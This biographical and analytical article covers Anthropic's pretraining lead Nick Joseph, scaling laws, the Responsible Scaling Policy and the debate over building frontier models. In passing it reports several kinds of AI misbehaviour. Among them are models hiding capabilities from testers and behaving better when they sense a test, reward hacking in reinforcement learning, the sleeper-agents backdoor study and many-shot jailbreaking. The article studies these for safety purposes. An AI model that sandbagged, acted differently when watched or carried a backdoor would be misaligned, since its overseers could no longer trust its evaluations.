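# Nick Joseph on Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and pretraining

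## Nick Joseph's career, his research papers and how he explains pretraining

Nick Joseph leads pretraining at Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude AI models. Pretraining is the first and historically the largest stage in building such a model. The model learns to predict the next word in a vast body of text, and picks up most of its knowledge by doing so. Outside the company, people know Joseph mainly for a long interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, which recorded it on 30 May 2024 and published it that August. In it he defended Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules that ties the company's precautions to what its models can do. He also argued that people who worry about AI can have good reasons to help build the most capable models.

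### From poverty research to Anthropic

Joseph originally planned to get a doctorate, become an economist and work on global poverty. While he was an intern at GiveWell, which evaluates charities, people there told him to worry about superintelligent AI instead. He thought they were crazy, but he kept arguing with them and, by his own account, felt he lost every debate. After a few years of this, and after finding the path into economics harder than he had expected, he changed fields.

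He first worked on computer vision at Vicarious, a company that had set out to build general AI and had shifted towards robotics. 80,000 Hours then pressed him to move to safety work immediately. OpenAI turned him down twice. In the meantime, Vicarious let him spend half his time reading safety papers, and he wrote summaries for Rohin Shah's Alignment Newsletter, a digest of the field. OpenAI accepted his third application, and he spent about eight months on its safety team. He mostly studied code models, because he saw a model that can write code as the first step towards one that can improve itself.

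Then the leads of that team left, most of them to start Anthropic, and Joseph followed. The new company had no code yet. He found he was most useful making training run faster, and he did that for a while before taking over the pretraining team, which then had five people. By May 2024 it had more than 40. He still held the job on 30 September 2025, when the start-up investor Y Combinator released a video interview with him, *Anthropic Head of Pretraining on Scaling Laws*.

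"Early employee" is a safer description of Joseph than "founder". 80,000 Hours introduces him as "one of the original cofounders", but Joseph says he "went to join" the company and speaks of "the Anthropic founders" in the third person. Anthropic's usage agrees with his. In December 2024 it released a filmed conversation among seven co-founders, Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Chris Olah, and Joseph was not among them.

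### Prediction, loss and scaling laws

In pretraining, a language model is given the start of a sentence from the web and assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next. Training software then takes the probability the model gave to the token that actually followed and computes a penalty, the negative natural logarithm of that probability. The penalty is about 1.39 for a probability of 0.25, 0.69 for 0.5, and zero for 1. The average penalty over a large body of text is called the loss. After each batch of text, the software adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers inside it, in the direction that would have reduced the penalty.

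Some researchers instead quote perplexity, which is the number *e* raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 4 means the model's predictions are as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely words.

Pretraining gets a surprising amount out of the narrow task of predicting text. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, treats prediction and compression as the same thing, since a good predictor of text can also store it in less space. He describes the other techniques of modern AI as mostly ways of harnessing the intelligence that this process yields. At Anthropic, separate fine-tuning teams then turn the raw model, which predicts web text, into a usable assistant.

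What made companies willing to spend heavily on this was the discovery that loss falls on a schedule. Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues, then mostly at OpenAI, published the best-known version in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). They found that if model size and data grow in the right proportion to computing power, loss varies roughly as

loss ∝ compute^(−0.05)

Quadrupling the compute therefore cuts the loss by about 7%, since 4^(−0.05) is about 0.93. Ten times the compute cuts it by about 11%, and halving it would take 2^20, or roughly a million, times the compute. These are poor returns by most standards, but the law was valuable because a company could measure the curve on cheap models and use it to predict the loss of an expensive one. Joseph credits that predictability with giving OpenAI the confidence to train GPT-3, which was costly for its time.

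In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind corrected the 2020 numbers, showing that the recommended recipe put too much compute into bigger models and too little into more data. The general shape of the results did not change.

The scaling law also shows how much extra computing power would match the gain from a better algorithm. Suppose a researcher finds an algorithm that lowers the next model's loss by 7% on the same hardware. Under the 2020 exponent, getting the same improvement without it would take four times as many chips. Anthropic uses the term "effective compute" for computing power adjusted for better algorithms, so two models with the same loss count as equal however they reached it. Joseph says the measure is easy enough to check at every step of a training run, which is why the company used it to decide when a model was due for safety tests.

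### Four papers from Anthropic's first years

Joseph was a co-author, but not a lead author, of four papers from 2021 and 2022 about what comes after pretraining or what pretraining produces inside a model. The contribution statement of the 2022 paper on training an assistant lists him among the people who led model pretraining. This matches his own account of those years, in which he helped supply the models that his colleagues studied.

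In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Amanda Askell, Yuntao Bai and colleagues tried the simplest methods first. They gave a pretrained model a long prompt of sample conversations with a well-behaved assistant. This alone made the model more helpful, honest and harmless, and larger models improved more. They also compared ways of training on human judgements. Training a model to rank better and worse answers worked much better than training it to imitate good ones when answers varied by degree in quality, but the methods performed about equally well when answers were simply right or wrong.

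For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai and colleagues paid workers to chat with a model that offered two replies at a time. The workers picked the more helpful reply or, when they were trying to provoke bad behaviour, the more harmful one. The researchers trained a second model to predict these choices, then used reinforcement learning, which strengthens rewarded behaviour, to tune the assistant to score well with the second model. Small models lost some general ability, while those with 13 and 52 billion parameters mostly held steady or improved on standard language tests. Helpfulness and harmlessness conflicted, and heavy training on harmlessness made the assistant evasive.

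The other two papers belong to interpretability, which tries to work out what a trained network is computing. One of them studies small versions of the transformer, the network design behind Claude and its rivals. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021), by Nelson Elhage, Neel Nanda and colleagues, examines transformers with at most two layers, made only of attention, the component that carries information from earlier words to later ones. A transformer with no attention layers can learn only which word tends to follow which. When there are two layers, pairs of attention units combine into what the paper calls induction heads, which find the last place the current word appeared and raise the odds of whatever came next there. For example, if a text has mentioned "Nick Joseph" once, "Joseph" becomes a good guess after the next "Nick".

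Catherine Olsson, Elhage and colleagues looked for the same mechanism in larger models in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022). During a short period early in training, induction heads formed in their models of two or more layers, and the models abruptly got better at using the start of a text to predict the rest. The loss curve has a visible bump at that point. In small models, the researchers could disable the heads and see the ability disappear. For large models, their evidence was mainly that the two changes happened at the same time. The finding is a useful corrective to the scaling law because a loss curve that looks smooth overall can contain a sudden change in what a model can do.

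### Doubts about scaling, and what slows it down

Asked in 2024 what people get wrong about training, Joseph told 80,000 Hours that they doubt scaling will keep working. Each time a company uses more compute and gets a better model, he said, many people respond that this was the last time it would work. He thinks the idea of scaling is unintuitive. A model may already have hundreds of billions of parameters and have been trained on a large part of the internet, and the proposed remedy for its failings is trillions of parameters and more internet data, which is not how anyone educates a child.

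His other, more technical explanation is that scaling up is hard to do correctly. When a team makes a mistake, more compute stops producing better models, which is exactly what would happen at a real limit. "It's always hard to know if it's you messing up", he said.

This is a fair point from someone who has done the work, but it makes the claim hard for outsiders to test, since a believer can blame any disappointing model on an undiscovered bug. The claim still has content because a team that has fitted the law's curve to small runs can predict what loss a large run should reach, and look for the fault when the run falls short. Outsiders had no such curve for Anthropic's models until December 2026.

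When the host suggested that a model learning from human text might slow down near the human level, Joseph agreed that there are some tasks at which more pretraining data would not make models superhuman. He said it would make them superhuman in breadth, as Claude already was. He declined to guess how fast progress would be past the human level, since millions of AI researchers running as software might speed it up, but the problems also get harder.

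The usual list of bottlenecks is data, compute and algorithms. Joseph replaces algorithms with people, who produce them, and adds time, though he says this may reflect a manager's bias. In May 2024 he thought that Anthropic had a good deal of compute and data, and that people and time were the tighter constraints. An idea has to be added to the code base, then tested in cheap experiments, then in expensive ones. A simple idea might take a day and a complicated one months. More staff can run more experiments in parallel, but some work must be done in sequence, because researchers need to understand one result before designing the next experiment.

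He also did not see progress speeding up at that point. He had spent years at Vicarious getting a robot to locate an object and drop it in a box. At OpenAI he found it "shockingly easy" to get a model to write code, because hardly anyone had tried. By 2024 the easy improvements had been made, and far more people were working on the hard ones with far more computers. He guessed that the two effects roughly cancelled out. Progress came in bursts, with a month of breakthroughs and then a month when nothing worked.

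This view also explains his main disagreement with 80,000 Hours' career advice, which he thought pushed people too much towards research and too little towards engineering. He uses "research" to mean choosing the questions, designing the experiments and interpreting the results, and "engineering" to mean building the experiments and the tools that let everyone else run theirs quickly. In his example, thinking of a new network design might take an hour, while implementing it takes a week and analysing the results takes a few days. Bad tools also affect which questions get studied, because people drift away from those where every experiment is slow and painful. He guessed that 60% or 70% of his team were stronger as engineers than as researchers, and said he was keenest to hire more engineers, including specialists in making custom AI chips run efficiently who might know little about AI.

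### The 99% figure and the 2026 loss curves

In the 2024 interview, Joseph said that pretraining had historically taken a large share of the computing power that goes into a model, "maybe 99% in many cases". That number, now dated, described only compute. Figures that Anthropic released two and a half years later show that pretraining quickly stopped accounting for nearly all of a model's ability.

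On 4 December 2026, Kaplan published Anthropic's pretraining loss for successive Claude models in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan, now the company's chief science officer, was responding to Pachocki, who had released OpenAI's loss curve on 22 November and proposed that companies adopt common limits based partly on loss. Each company would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Anthropic was already discussing slowing down, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had just delayed its next pretraining run.

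Kaplan mainly cautions that loss measures only the raw model and does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches a model skills such as solving science problems and writing code. In *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 collected the figures from his charts. The capability score is Anthropic's in-house version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number.

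| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 (OpenAI) | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 (OpenAI) | 0.902 | 149 |
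| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | 0.876 | 137 |

Anthropic and OpenAI measure loss on different data and in different units, so only the shapes of their curves are comparable, as Faisal notes in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (2026). The capability scores also need some care, because Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal set-up and OpenAI's models as released to the public. Within each family, though, scores clearly rose with almost no change in loss. The last of three consecutive Claude Sonnet models scored more than ten points above the first, and o3 scored 22 points above GPT-4o. Lorica attributes much of o3's gain to reinforcement learning in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026).

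Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who has long criticised the companies' safety plans, draws a stronger conclusion in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026). He reads OpenAI's curve as showing that its progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely after pretraining. On that reading, the people who doubted scaling had noticed a real slowdown but were wrong to take it for a limit. GPT-4.5, a larger model, did reach a lower loss in that period, and in 2026 the curve turned sharply down. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), written for the evaluation nonprofit METR, Cotra and Denain estimate that the logarithm of OpenAI's perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. The machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka, in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026), thinks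 the data settle the question. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord worries the bend is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts it, but OpenAI concedes that it had little held-out text to measure on.

Anthropic's loss dropped too, from 0.313 for the first Claude in March 2023 to 0.237 for Fable 5.2. If the 2020 exponent applied to Anthropic's data, which nobody outside the company can check, that drop would correspond to about 260 times more effective compute. Much of that did not come from bigger training runs. McCandlish, now Anthropic's chief architect, disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 each took less than 10^26 operations to train, a threshold that several American AI laws use to identify frontier models. According to 机器之心, Kaplan credits algorithms with most of the recent growth in ability, but still calls compute perhaps the most important resource,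 since experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all use it. This complicates the simplest version of Joseph's case, that more compute produces a better model, but it fits his view of the bottlenecks, since he says people are needed to improve the algorithms.

Kaplan has two further objections to a limit on loss. First, a company could make its loss look worse at almost no cost, for instance by changing how it winds down the last phase of pretraining, because customers don't pay for a low loss. Second, a cap would push companies towards smaller pretrained models with heavier reinforcement learning, which he considers more dangerous. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, and a badly designed reward in any of them can teach a model to pursue a high score instead of the intended goal. As evidence, he compares four recent Claude models that went through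 the same later training. In automated audits, the smallest, Haiku 5.5, scored 3.19 for misaligned behaviour and the largest, Fable 5.2, scored 2.67, where lower is better. Kaplan rightly calls this preliminary, since Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being tested, which may explain some of its good behaviour.

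## His 2024 defence of the Responsible Scaling Policy

In his 2024 interview with Rob Wiblin for 80,000 Hours, Joseph defended the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), then in force, which took effect on 19 September 2023 (Anthropic 2023). Anthropic has since revised the policy, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is version 3.4.

The idea came from the evaluation nonprofit METR, then known as ARC Evals. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) defines such a policy as one that specifies what level of AI capability a developer can handle safely with its current protections, and when it should stop releasing or scaling up models until those protections improve. OpenAI published a similar framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind did so shortly before the interview.

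Joseph began by saying that designing the policy was "not my direct role" and that the colleagues who had worked on it knew the details better. He knew it from having to work under it. Anthropic tested Claude 3 partway through training, so his team had to plan the run around the tests or risk halting it if they weren't ready. Where his account differs from the written policy, the policy is the better guide to what Anthropic had promised.

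### How the policy worked in May 2024

The policy covered only catastrophes, meaning something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage directly caused by a model. Anthropic sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modelled on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Each level paired a degree of danger with a set of precautions. A chess program counted as ASL-1 and Claude 3 as ASL-2. An ASL-2 model might give some information about bioweapons, but not reliably or usefully enough to improve on a search engine. A model reached ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and operate without human help. Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 before training any ASL-3 model.

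Joseph used "red-line capabilities" to mean abilities a model should not have until the next set of precautions is in place. His examples were letting a non-expert make a weapon of mass destruction as easily as an expert could, helping with a very large cyberattack, and performing tasks that are precursors to autonomy. He said the last was the hardest to define.

A model would pass a test for the red line itself only once it was already dangerous. Anthropic therefore used easier tests, which Joseph called "yellow lines", that a model should pass before it reaches that point. For biological weapons, Anthropic tested Claude 3 with multiple-choice questions and ran trials in which people attempted relevant tasks with either Claude or a search engine. For autonomy, the 2023 text lists five sample tasks that would each take an expert two to eight hours. One is to write a program that spreads across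 unprotected machines, and another is to tamper with an open-source language model so that it insults anyone who asks its birthday.

Wiblin understood the autonomy threshold as success half the time. Joseph, who said he did not remember the exact figures, defended that as a measure of reliability. The written threshold was easier to reach. A model passed a task if it succeeded once in ten tries, and it reached the threshold if it passed at least half the tasks, or three out of five. A model that succeeds on only 10% of attempts therefore has about a 65% chance of passing a given task (1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 0.65). Joseph did explain why the bar was so low, saying that it is often easier to train a model from 10% success to 70% than from zero to 10%.

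The testers also had to get past the model's refusals. Anyone who stole Claude could cheaply train away its refusals to help with weapons, so Anthropic wanted to know what the model could do without them.

If a test came back positive and the ASL-3 precautions were ready, Anthropic would switch them on and continue training. If they weren't ready, it had to pause training and study the model. It might conclude that the test was too easy and the model was nowhere near dangerous. It would then write a better test, get the board to approve the change and resume training. If the model was close to the red line, training would stay paused until the precautions were ready.

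Those precautions included security strong enough that criminals and terrorist groups would be unlikely to steal the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up, and a state could do so only at significant expense. Before release, leading experts had to spend dozens of hours on each subject trying to get the model to help cause a catastrophe, and fail. They had to repeat these attempts for each way of using the model, so adding image input or customer fine-tuning required more testing.

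### The safety buffer in numbers

The scheme depends on the yellow line coming well before the red one. Joseph said it would be "really scary" if the gap were a week of training. Anthropic set the gap in effective compute, which counts better algorithms as well as more computing power. It would test a model after every fourfold increase, and it aimed to make the tests easy enough that they would first come out positive at a sixth of the effective compute needed to reach the red line.

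Say the tests would first come out positive at an effective compute of C, which puts the red line at 6C. In the worst case, Anthropic tests the model just below C, finds nothing, and does not test again until just below 4C. The remaining margin is then

6C / 4C = 1.5

At best, a test falls exactly at C and leaves the full factor of six, while a test at 2C leaves a factor of three. Under the 2020 scaling law, going from 4C to 6C, a factor of 1.5, lowers loss by about 2%. On a fixed set of chips, a run that took two months to reach 4C would reach 6C about a month later, and Anthropic intended to keep training during the tests.

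Wiblin told Joseph that Mowshowitz thought the four and the six were too close together. Mowshowitz's criticism in *On Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) is harsher. He distrusts the assumption that abilities grow smoothly with compute. If a model jumped past the red line, he argues, changing the numbers to two and ten would not fix the problem, because the jump would prove that Anthropic had misunderstood how abilities develop. He says Anthropic would then have to treat every model as one safety level above its test results, and ideally stop scaling until it knew exactly what had happened.

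Joseph replied that the size of the buffer was a judgement call and that the exact jumps between models were confidential, but he disclosed that the step from Claude 2 to Claude 3 was bigger than the gap. He meant this to reassure, since it implies that Anthropic would never let a model improve by a whole generation between tests. But if he was referring to the sixfold buffer, it also implies that a single generation could take a model from below the yellow line to beyond the red one. Catching this would then depend entirely on tests in the middle of training, when a model still lacks the fine-tuning that brings out many of its abilities. Joseph also admitted that Anthropic did not really know how much effective compute separated the two lines. The six was a target, so the 1.5 is one too, and Mowshowitz has the stronger argument.

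An alarm tied to pretraining loss can also miss gains from fine-tuning and better tools, which can make a model more capable without changing that loss. To catch these gains, the 2023 policy separately required Anthropic to retest every three months.

Wiblin could not recall any provision for deleting a model that overshot. Joseph said the buffer meant Anthropic would never train such a model, but he thought it would have to consider deletion if it did so by accident. The policy's text did cover this case. It required Anthropic to lock down access to the weights immediately, and its chief executive and head of security to meet to decide whether to delete them.

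### Why he liked it

Joseph's favourite feature of the policy was that it separates whether a model is dangerous from what to do if it is. Someone who doubts that AI will ever be capable of causing a catastrophe can still agree that if tests show a model can do X, the company should do Y. *The current state of RSPs*, a later reference post, makes the same point about people who disagree over when the warning signs will appear.

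Wiblin asked whether any sceptics had changed their minds. Joseph acknowledged that some still saw no reason to think about the issue, and pointed to the similar policies at OpenAI and Google. Those policies are weak evidence that sceptics were persuaded, because the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already signed a public warning about extinction from AI in 2023. The argument also shifts some of the disagreement to the tests, since people who accept the rule can still dispute whether a given test has shown that the model can do X.

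His argument about incentives is better. When missing precautions can block a launch, he said, safety teams face the same pressure as product teams, and the company has to judge its safety work by results rather than effort. Someone from a safety team asked him roughly every week when ASL-3 would arrive, because the team's deadline depended on when a model reached a certain capability. He added that 8% of staff worked on security. Anthropic's *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), published ten days before the interview, gives the same figure for "security-adjacent" work and credits the policy with helping the security team set priorities. When announcing the policy, Anthropic (2023) hoped that other companies would adopt it too and that competition would then reward solving safety problems.

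The same pressure can push people to declare a problem solved. Anthropic gave this as a reason to specify in advance which test results would count as intolerable.

Joseph also liked that the policy imposes restrictions only when they are needed. If he expected ASL-3 in two years and it took ten, Anthropic would not have spent the extra eight years under burdensome restrictions. Wiblin suggested practising the stricter precautions early to learn how they work in daily use. Joseph thought that would sacrifice the benefits of harmless models and make people think the company was crazy. He did think Anthropic should practise its testing. Running the full process on Claude 3 had felt "kind of silly", since he was confident that a model slightly better than GPT-4 would not cause a catastrophe, but he wanted the company to make its mistakes while they would do little harm. He thought most of the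 cost of testing was staff time rather than computing.

Finally, he thought regulators could learn from companies' experience. Nobody yet knew what tests a law should require, so companies could try different policies and publish the results, and policymakers could adopt what worked. He preferred this to an immediate pause, which he expected only the most careful companies to observe.

### Vague words, self-marking and missing numbers

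Wiblin first complained about the policy's wording, asking who decides what is "unlikely", "significant" or "substantial". Joseph called the criticism valid and said the policy relied heavily on people interpreting it in good faith. He hoped to make it more concrete over time, but said that a precise rule that turned out to be wrong would do harm, and that changing it would damage the policy's credibility. He pointed to whistleblower protections and public discussion as checks, and said that strict requirements would ultimately need regulation. Anthropic had recently let staff report violations anonymously, though only to its own Responsible Scaling Officer. LessWrong commenters welcomed the change and asked about an outside auditor and a way to report violations to governments.

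This mostly concedes the point. Mowshowitz deliberately reads the policy as though he did not trust the company, because other companies might copy the rules and the people applying them will be under great pressure. Joseph's confidence in his colleagues may be well founded, but it does not address those concerns.

Outsiders also could not check the work. Wiblin compared Anthropic to a corporation that audits its own accounts, and said he would rather have a group with different incentives decide whether a model was too dangerous. Joseph agreed: "I would also feel more comfortable if that was the case." But he thought outside auditing was impractical for the moment, because accountancy is an established profession with clear rules and nobody had an equivalent for certifying that a model cannot spread across the internet.

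That was a fair account of 2024, but it explains only why Anthropic had no trusted certifier. Anthropic could still have invited imperfect outside checks, and to some extent it had. ARC Evals helped design the autonomy tests, and its parent organisation had worked with Anthropic on testing an earlier model. The 2023 text mentions external audits only in its sketch of ASL-4. Anthropic itself could rule that an alarm had been false and write a new test. Mowshowitz worries that this makes alarms too easy to dismiss, though he accepts that people avoid raising an alarm they cannot withdraw.

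Joseph said several times that the policy was no substitute for regulation, partly because only regulation can reach companies that have no such policy. The people who invented the idea agreed. METR expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who helped develop RSPs, says the same in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023). People disagree about whether company policies make good laws more or less likely. Christiano thought more likely, and said he would otherwise have significant reservations. One critic, whom Mowshowitz quotes, feared that the policies would use up a brief period of political attention on something weak.

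Wiblin's final view was close to Joseph's. He called the policies "a solid step forward" and a good way to find out what works, but thought legislation and outside bodies would eventually have to take over for the policies to achieve their full potential.

The policy also gave no probability of harm, and specialists in risk management objected strongly to this. According to Mowshowitz, Simeon Campos, founder of the French nonprofit SaferAI, wanted companies to state how likely and how large a risk they would accept, and thought the existing policies were so loose that they should count as harmful by default. *Responsible Scaling*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, tentatively proposes setting the risk threshold for ASL-3 a hundred times lower than the one for ASL-4. A company that chose a 1 in 10,000 annual chance of catastrophe for ASL-4 would then choose 1 in a million for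 ASL-3, in both cases before counting any safeguards.

Joseph replied that people hear a percentage and assume a calculation lies behind it. No one has observed enough attempts by governments to steal a model to calculate a success rate, so the figure would be a security expert's judgement, which outsiders could not verify. Wiblin granted that a company acting in bad faith could always claim to be under the limit. This argument is Joseph's strongest, but it does not address Wiblin's other reason for wanting numbers. If Anthropic privately put the chance of theft at 2% a year and publicly called it "very unlikely", a government might never learn that there was a decision to make. Joseph said that staff should estimate such figures and share them with close colleagues, and it is hard to see why they could not give them to legislators with the same caveats.

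When asked for his own reservations, he named two others. His main one was weak elicitation, the possibility that Anthropic's testers would fail to draw out a dangerous ability that the model had. "No negative result is final," he said, since a better researcher might succeed. The second was that a capable model might hide what it can do. He hoped that weaker models would try this first and get caught, but acknowledged that a sudden jump in ability could defeat the plan. Anthropic described a further difficulty with elicitation, which is that there is no clear line between trying extremely hard to elicit an ability and training the model to have it. Weak elicitation also uses up the buffer, and if better prompting is worth a factor of 1.5 in effective compute, it leaves no margin in the worst case.

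His second worry was risks that nobody had foreseen or that arrived earlier than expected. He thought outsiders could help most here by describing new threats and writing ready-made tests that a busy company could run.

### Four answers that later events can test

When Wiblin asked on Twitter for objections to the policy, the most common was that nothing legally stopped Anthropic from dropping it when it mattered. Joseph answered that the policy would be hard to break. The board had formally adopted it, so anyone who wanted to ignore it would need the board, the leadership and the employees to go along. He said he would refuse an order to train a model in violation of the policy, and that his team would refuse if he gave them one. He could not picture anyone successfully arguing that the company should skip the RSP for one model because there was money to be made.

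This argument is persuasive about a secret or sudden breach, but much less so about an amendment, because staff who would refuse to break a rule may well follow a new one. An amendment needed only the board's approval after consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with no financial stake in Anthropic that elects some of its directors. Wiblin brought up OpenAI, whose nonprofit board had looked powerful until staff and investors opposed it. Joseph maintained that the trust had real authority, but agreed that everything ultimately depended on a culture of taking the risks seriously.

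Joseph's second answer was about promises that nobody knew how to keep. In its early sketch of ASL-4, Anthropic called for security that would make theft prohibitively costly even for a state, and said this would probably take new research and years of planning. Wiblin thought that when the time came, the company would have to choose between stopping for years and weakening the policy. Joseph said that Anthropic should pause and put all its effort into safety and security. If that failed, he said, it should try to convince governments and other companies that the danger was serious and imminent. This was consistent with the written policy, in which Anthropic had committed to managing its finances so that it could afford a pause.

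Wiblin pressed him on what would happen if rivals carried on regardless. Joseph said that Anthropic would never demand zero risk, that it could accept lower productivity for better security by restricting access to very few people, and that every company risks commercial failure. He also expected governments to act once the danger was clear. These answers describe what Anthropic ought to do, but give only modest reason to think it would. A participant in *What's up with "Responsible Scaling Policies"?* called the policy an IOU on the most important questions, though "probably ok-ish". A commenter on *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit* credited it with prompting other companies to act, but thought Anthropic had presented it misleadingly because it did not strictly require a pause.

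The third was about racing. Wiblin had read the policy as letting Anthropic proceed if a less careful competitor outpaced it. Joseph said the exception was "a last resort" and that falling behind commercially would not justify using it, but that in a high-stakes race near the end of AI development it could make sense to go ahead anyway. The policy's text was narrower than either man suggested. In it, Anthropic envisaged loosening the rules in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, and only in consultation with governments. Campos still objected that every developer can point to someone worse. Mowshowitz thought that a company that believed it had to race should openly violate its policy and accept the consequences.

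In his last answer, Joseph said people should judge Anthropic by its record, and should lose trust in it if it publicly changed the policy in a way that "everyone thought was silly and really added risks". He deserves credit for naming a condition, but it is hard to meet, because a change that added risk would not count if half the field thought it prudent.

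## The case for building frontier models at a safety-focused company

Even a company with a good safety policy may do harm if it speeds up the technology it is worried about. Mowshowitz made a similar argument in *Zvi Mowshowitz on sleeping on sleeper agents*, an 80,000 Hours interview published on 11 April 2024. He told Wiblin that a few hundred people, or perhaps a few thousand, directly advance the most capable AI models, and he advised anyone who shares his fears not to be one of them. Wiblin raised the argument when 80,000 Hours interviewed Joseph seven weeks later, summarizing it as the concern that capabilities work speeds up AI and leaves less time to make it safe. He noted that it arguably applied to Joseph's job.

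Mowshowitz made an exception for safety jobs at AI companies, as long as the work was genuine and did not end up advancing capabilities. He called it "indefensible and insane" to take a capabilities job at OpenAI or DeepMind in order to build a career or be a good influence. But he thought someone could reasonably consider Anthropic after talking to its staff and studying what they do, provided they would leave at once if asked to do something bad.

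### Skills, and the need for better models

Joseph largely agreed with him about career capital, the skills and reputation built in one job and used in a later one. He thinks AI is too young and fast-growing for people to have their greatest impact late in their careers, as they do in most fields. He guessed that tens of people worked on large language models in 2021 and thousands by 2024. Although he had improved since 2021, he thought he probably had more potential for impact then. Newcomers also have little to learn before they can contribute, and someone who expects AI to match human abilities in five years would spend 40% of that time on two years of training.

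Mowshowitz further objects that institutions change the people who join them. He thinks few people leave such a place after three years as the person they were when they arrived. If he is right, this also weakens Joseph's assurance that his team would refuse to break the Responsible Scaling Policy, because the job may gradually change what they are willing to refuse.

The two men disagree more about the direct effects of capabilities work. Joseph does not see capabilities and safety as separate tracks in a race. He says a lot of safety research relies on advances in capabilities, and his example is Anthropic's paper on many-shot jailbreaking, a way of getting past a model's refusals. That research needed models with a long context (the amount of text a model can take in at once). The example is weaker than it looks, because nobody had to worry about this flaw until companies built the long-context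 models needed to study it.

Wiblin asked why Anthropic needed to train Claude 4 when researchers still had so much to learn from Claude 3, or maybe even Claude 2. Joseph agreed that there was plenty to do with existing models. But he expects safety research to become better targeted as AI approaches the human level. Research in the last year before that point would be the best targeted but also the most rushed. Some research has to happen in sequence, so people also need to start early.

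Safety researchers can make progress now and still expect to make faster progress later, so Mowshowitz is too quick to mock people who claim both that the research needs better models and that it is already going well. But Joseph's answer explains only why researchers will eventually want better models. Training those models sooner brings forward the final year, when research is well targeted, and leaves less time before it, unless rivals would have set the same pace anyway.

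Anthropic's own research gives some support to each side. Its early interpretability work used tiny transformers that almost anyone could train. In its sleeper agents study, researchers trained a model to write sound code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Ordinary safety training failed to remove the behaviour. Because the researchers had planted it, they did not have to wait for a more advanced model to develop it. But the interpretability team later found the internal representation of the Golden Gate Bridge in a Claude model that customers were using, and made the model talk about the bridge constantly by strengthening that representation. This work needed a large model because it tested whether a method developed on toy models would scale.

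### If Anthropic disappeared

Most of Joseph's case depends on what rivals would do without Anthropic. He accepts that a strong competitor may push other companies to release models sooner and test them less. But he thinks commercial pressure was already intense after ChatGPT came out in 2022, and says he does not know how much Anthropic added to it.

Joseph suggests imagining that Anthropic's staff all disappeared, or that the company dissolved and they joined its competitors. He guesses that the competitors would not slow down and become much more cautious. If he expected them to, he says, he would conclude that "we're probably doing something wrong".

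The second version of this thought experiment is too favorable to Anthropic. It gives the competitors a large group of skilled researchers, who would help them go faster. A fairer comparison would be a world where those people had never built frontier models. The test is also too easy to pass, because rivals could keep racing without Anthropic but do so somewhat less intensely. A delay of a few months would matter to someone who thinks time is as scarce as Mowshowitz does.

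Nobody can observe what would have happened without Anthropic, but two kinds of evidence would help assess its effect on rivals. Rivals' internal records could show whether they moved up a launch or cut testing short because of a new Claude model. If Anthropic held a model back, outsiders could see whether competitors changed their schedules. Joseph had neither kind of evidence to offer in 2024.

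One criticism from within effective altruism, a movement whose members gave Anthropic early support, concerns work that several of the company's founders led at OpenAI on GPT-2 and GPT-3. The journalist Karen Hao reports in her book on OpenAI that Dario Amodei wanted to scale up as fast as possible while delaying release, and that some colleagues preferred to go more gradually. According to Hao, Google's leaders did not act on a proposal to pool computing power for one giant model until ChatGPT alarmed them. Chinese companies also waited for ChatGPT before spending heavily. If that is right, a small group of people changed the pace of the industry around 2020.

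This criticism is of the founders, who had left OpenAI before it released ChatGPT. Hao's account even supports Joseph's view that the pressure became intense once ChatGPT was out. But the criticism is a good reason to distrust the general claim that someone else would soon have done the same thing, which the critics say was one of the founders' justifications at OpenAI.

There is better evidence that Anthropic is more careful than its competitors. *Anthropic Tops 2026 AI Safety Index*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, reports that Anthropic came first of nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's 2026 safety index, although its score of 2.66 earned only a C+. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral all failed. The ranking fits Joseph's hope that Anthropic can set an example by staying at the frontier while putting safety first, but it does not show whether the other eight are moving faster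 because Anthropic exists.
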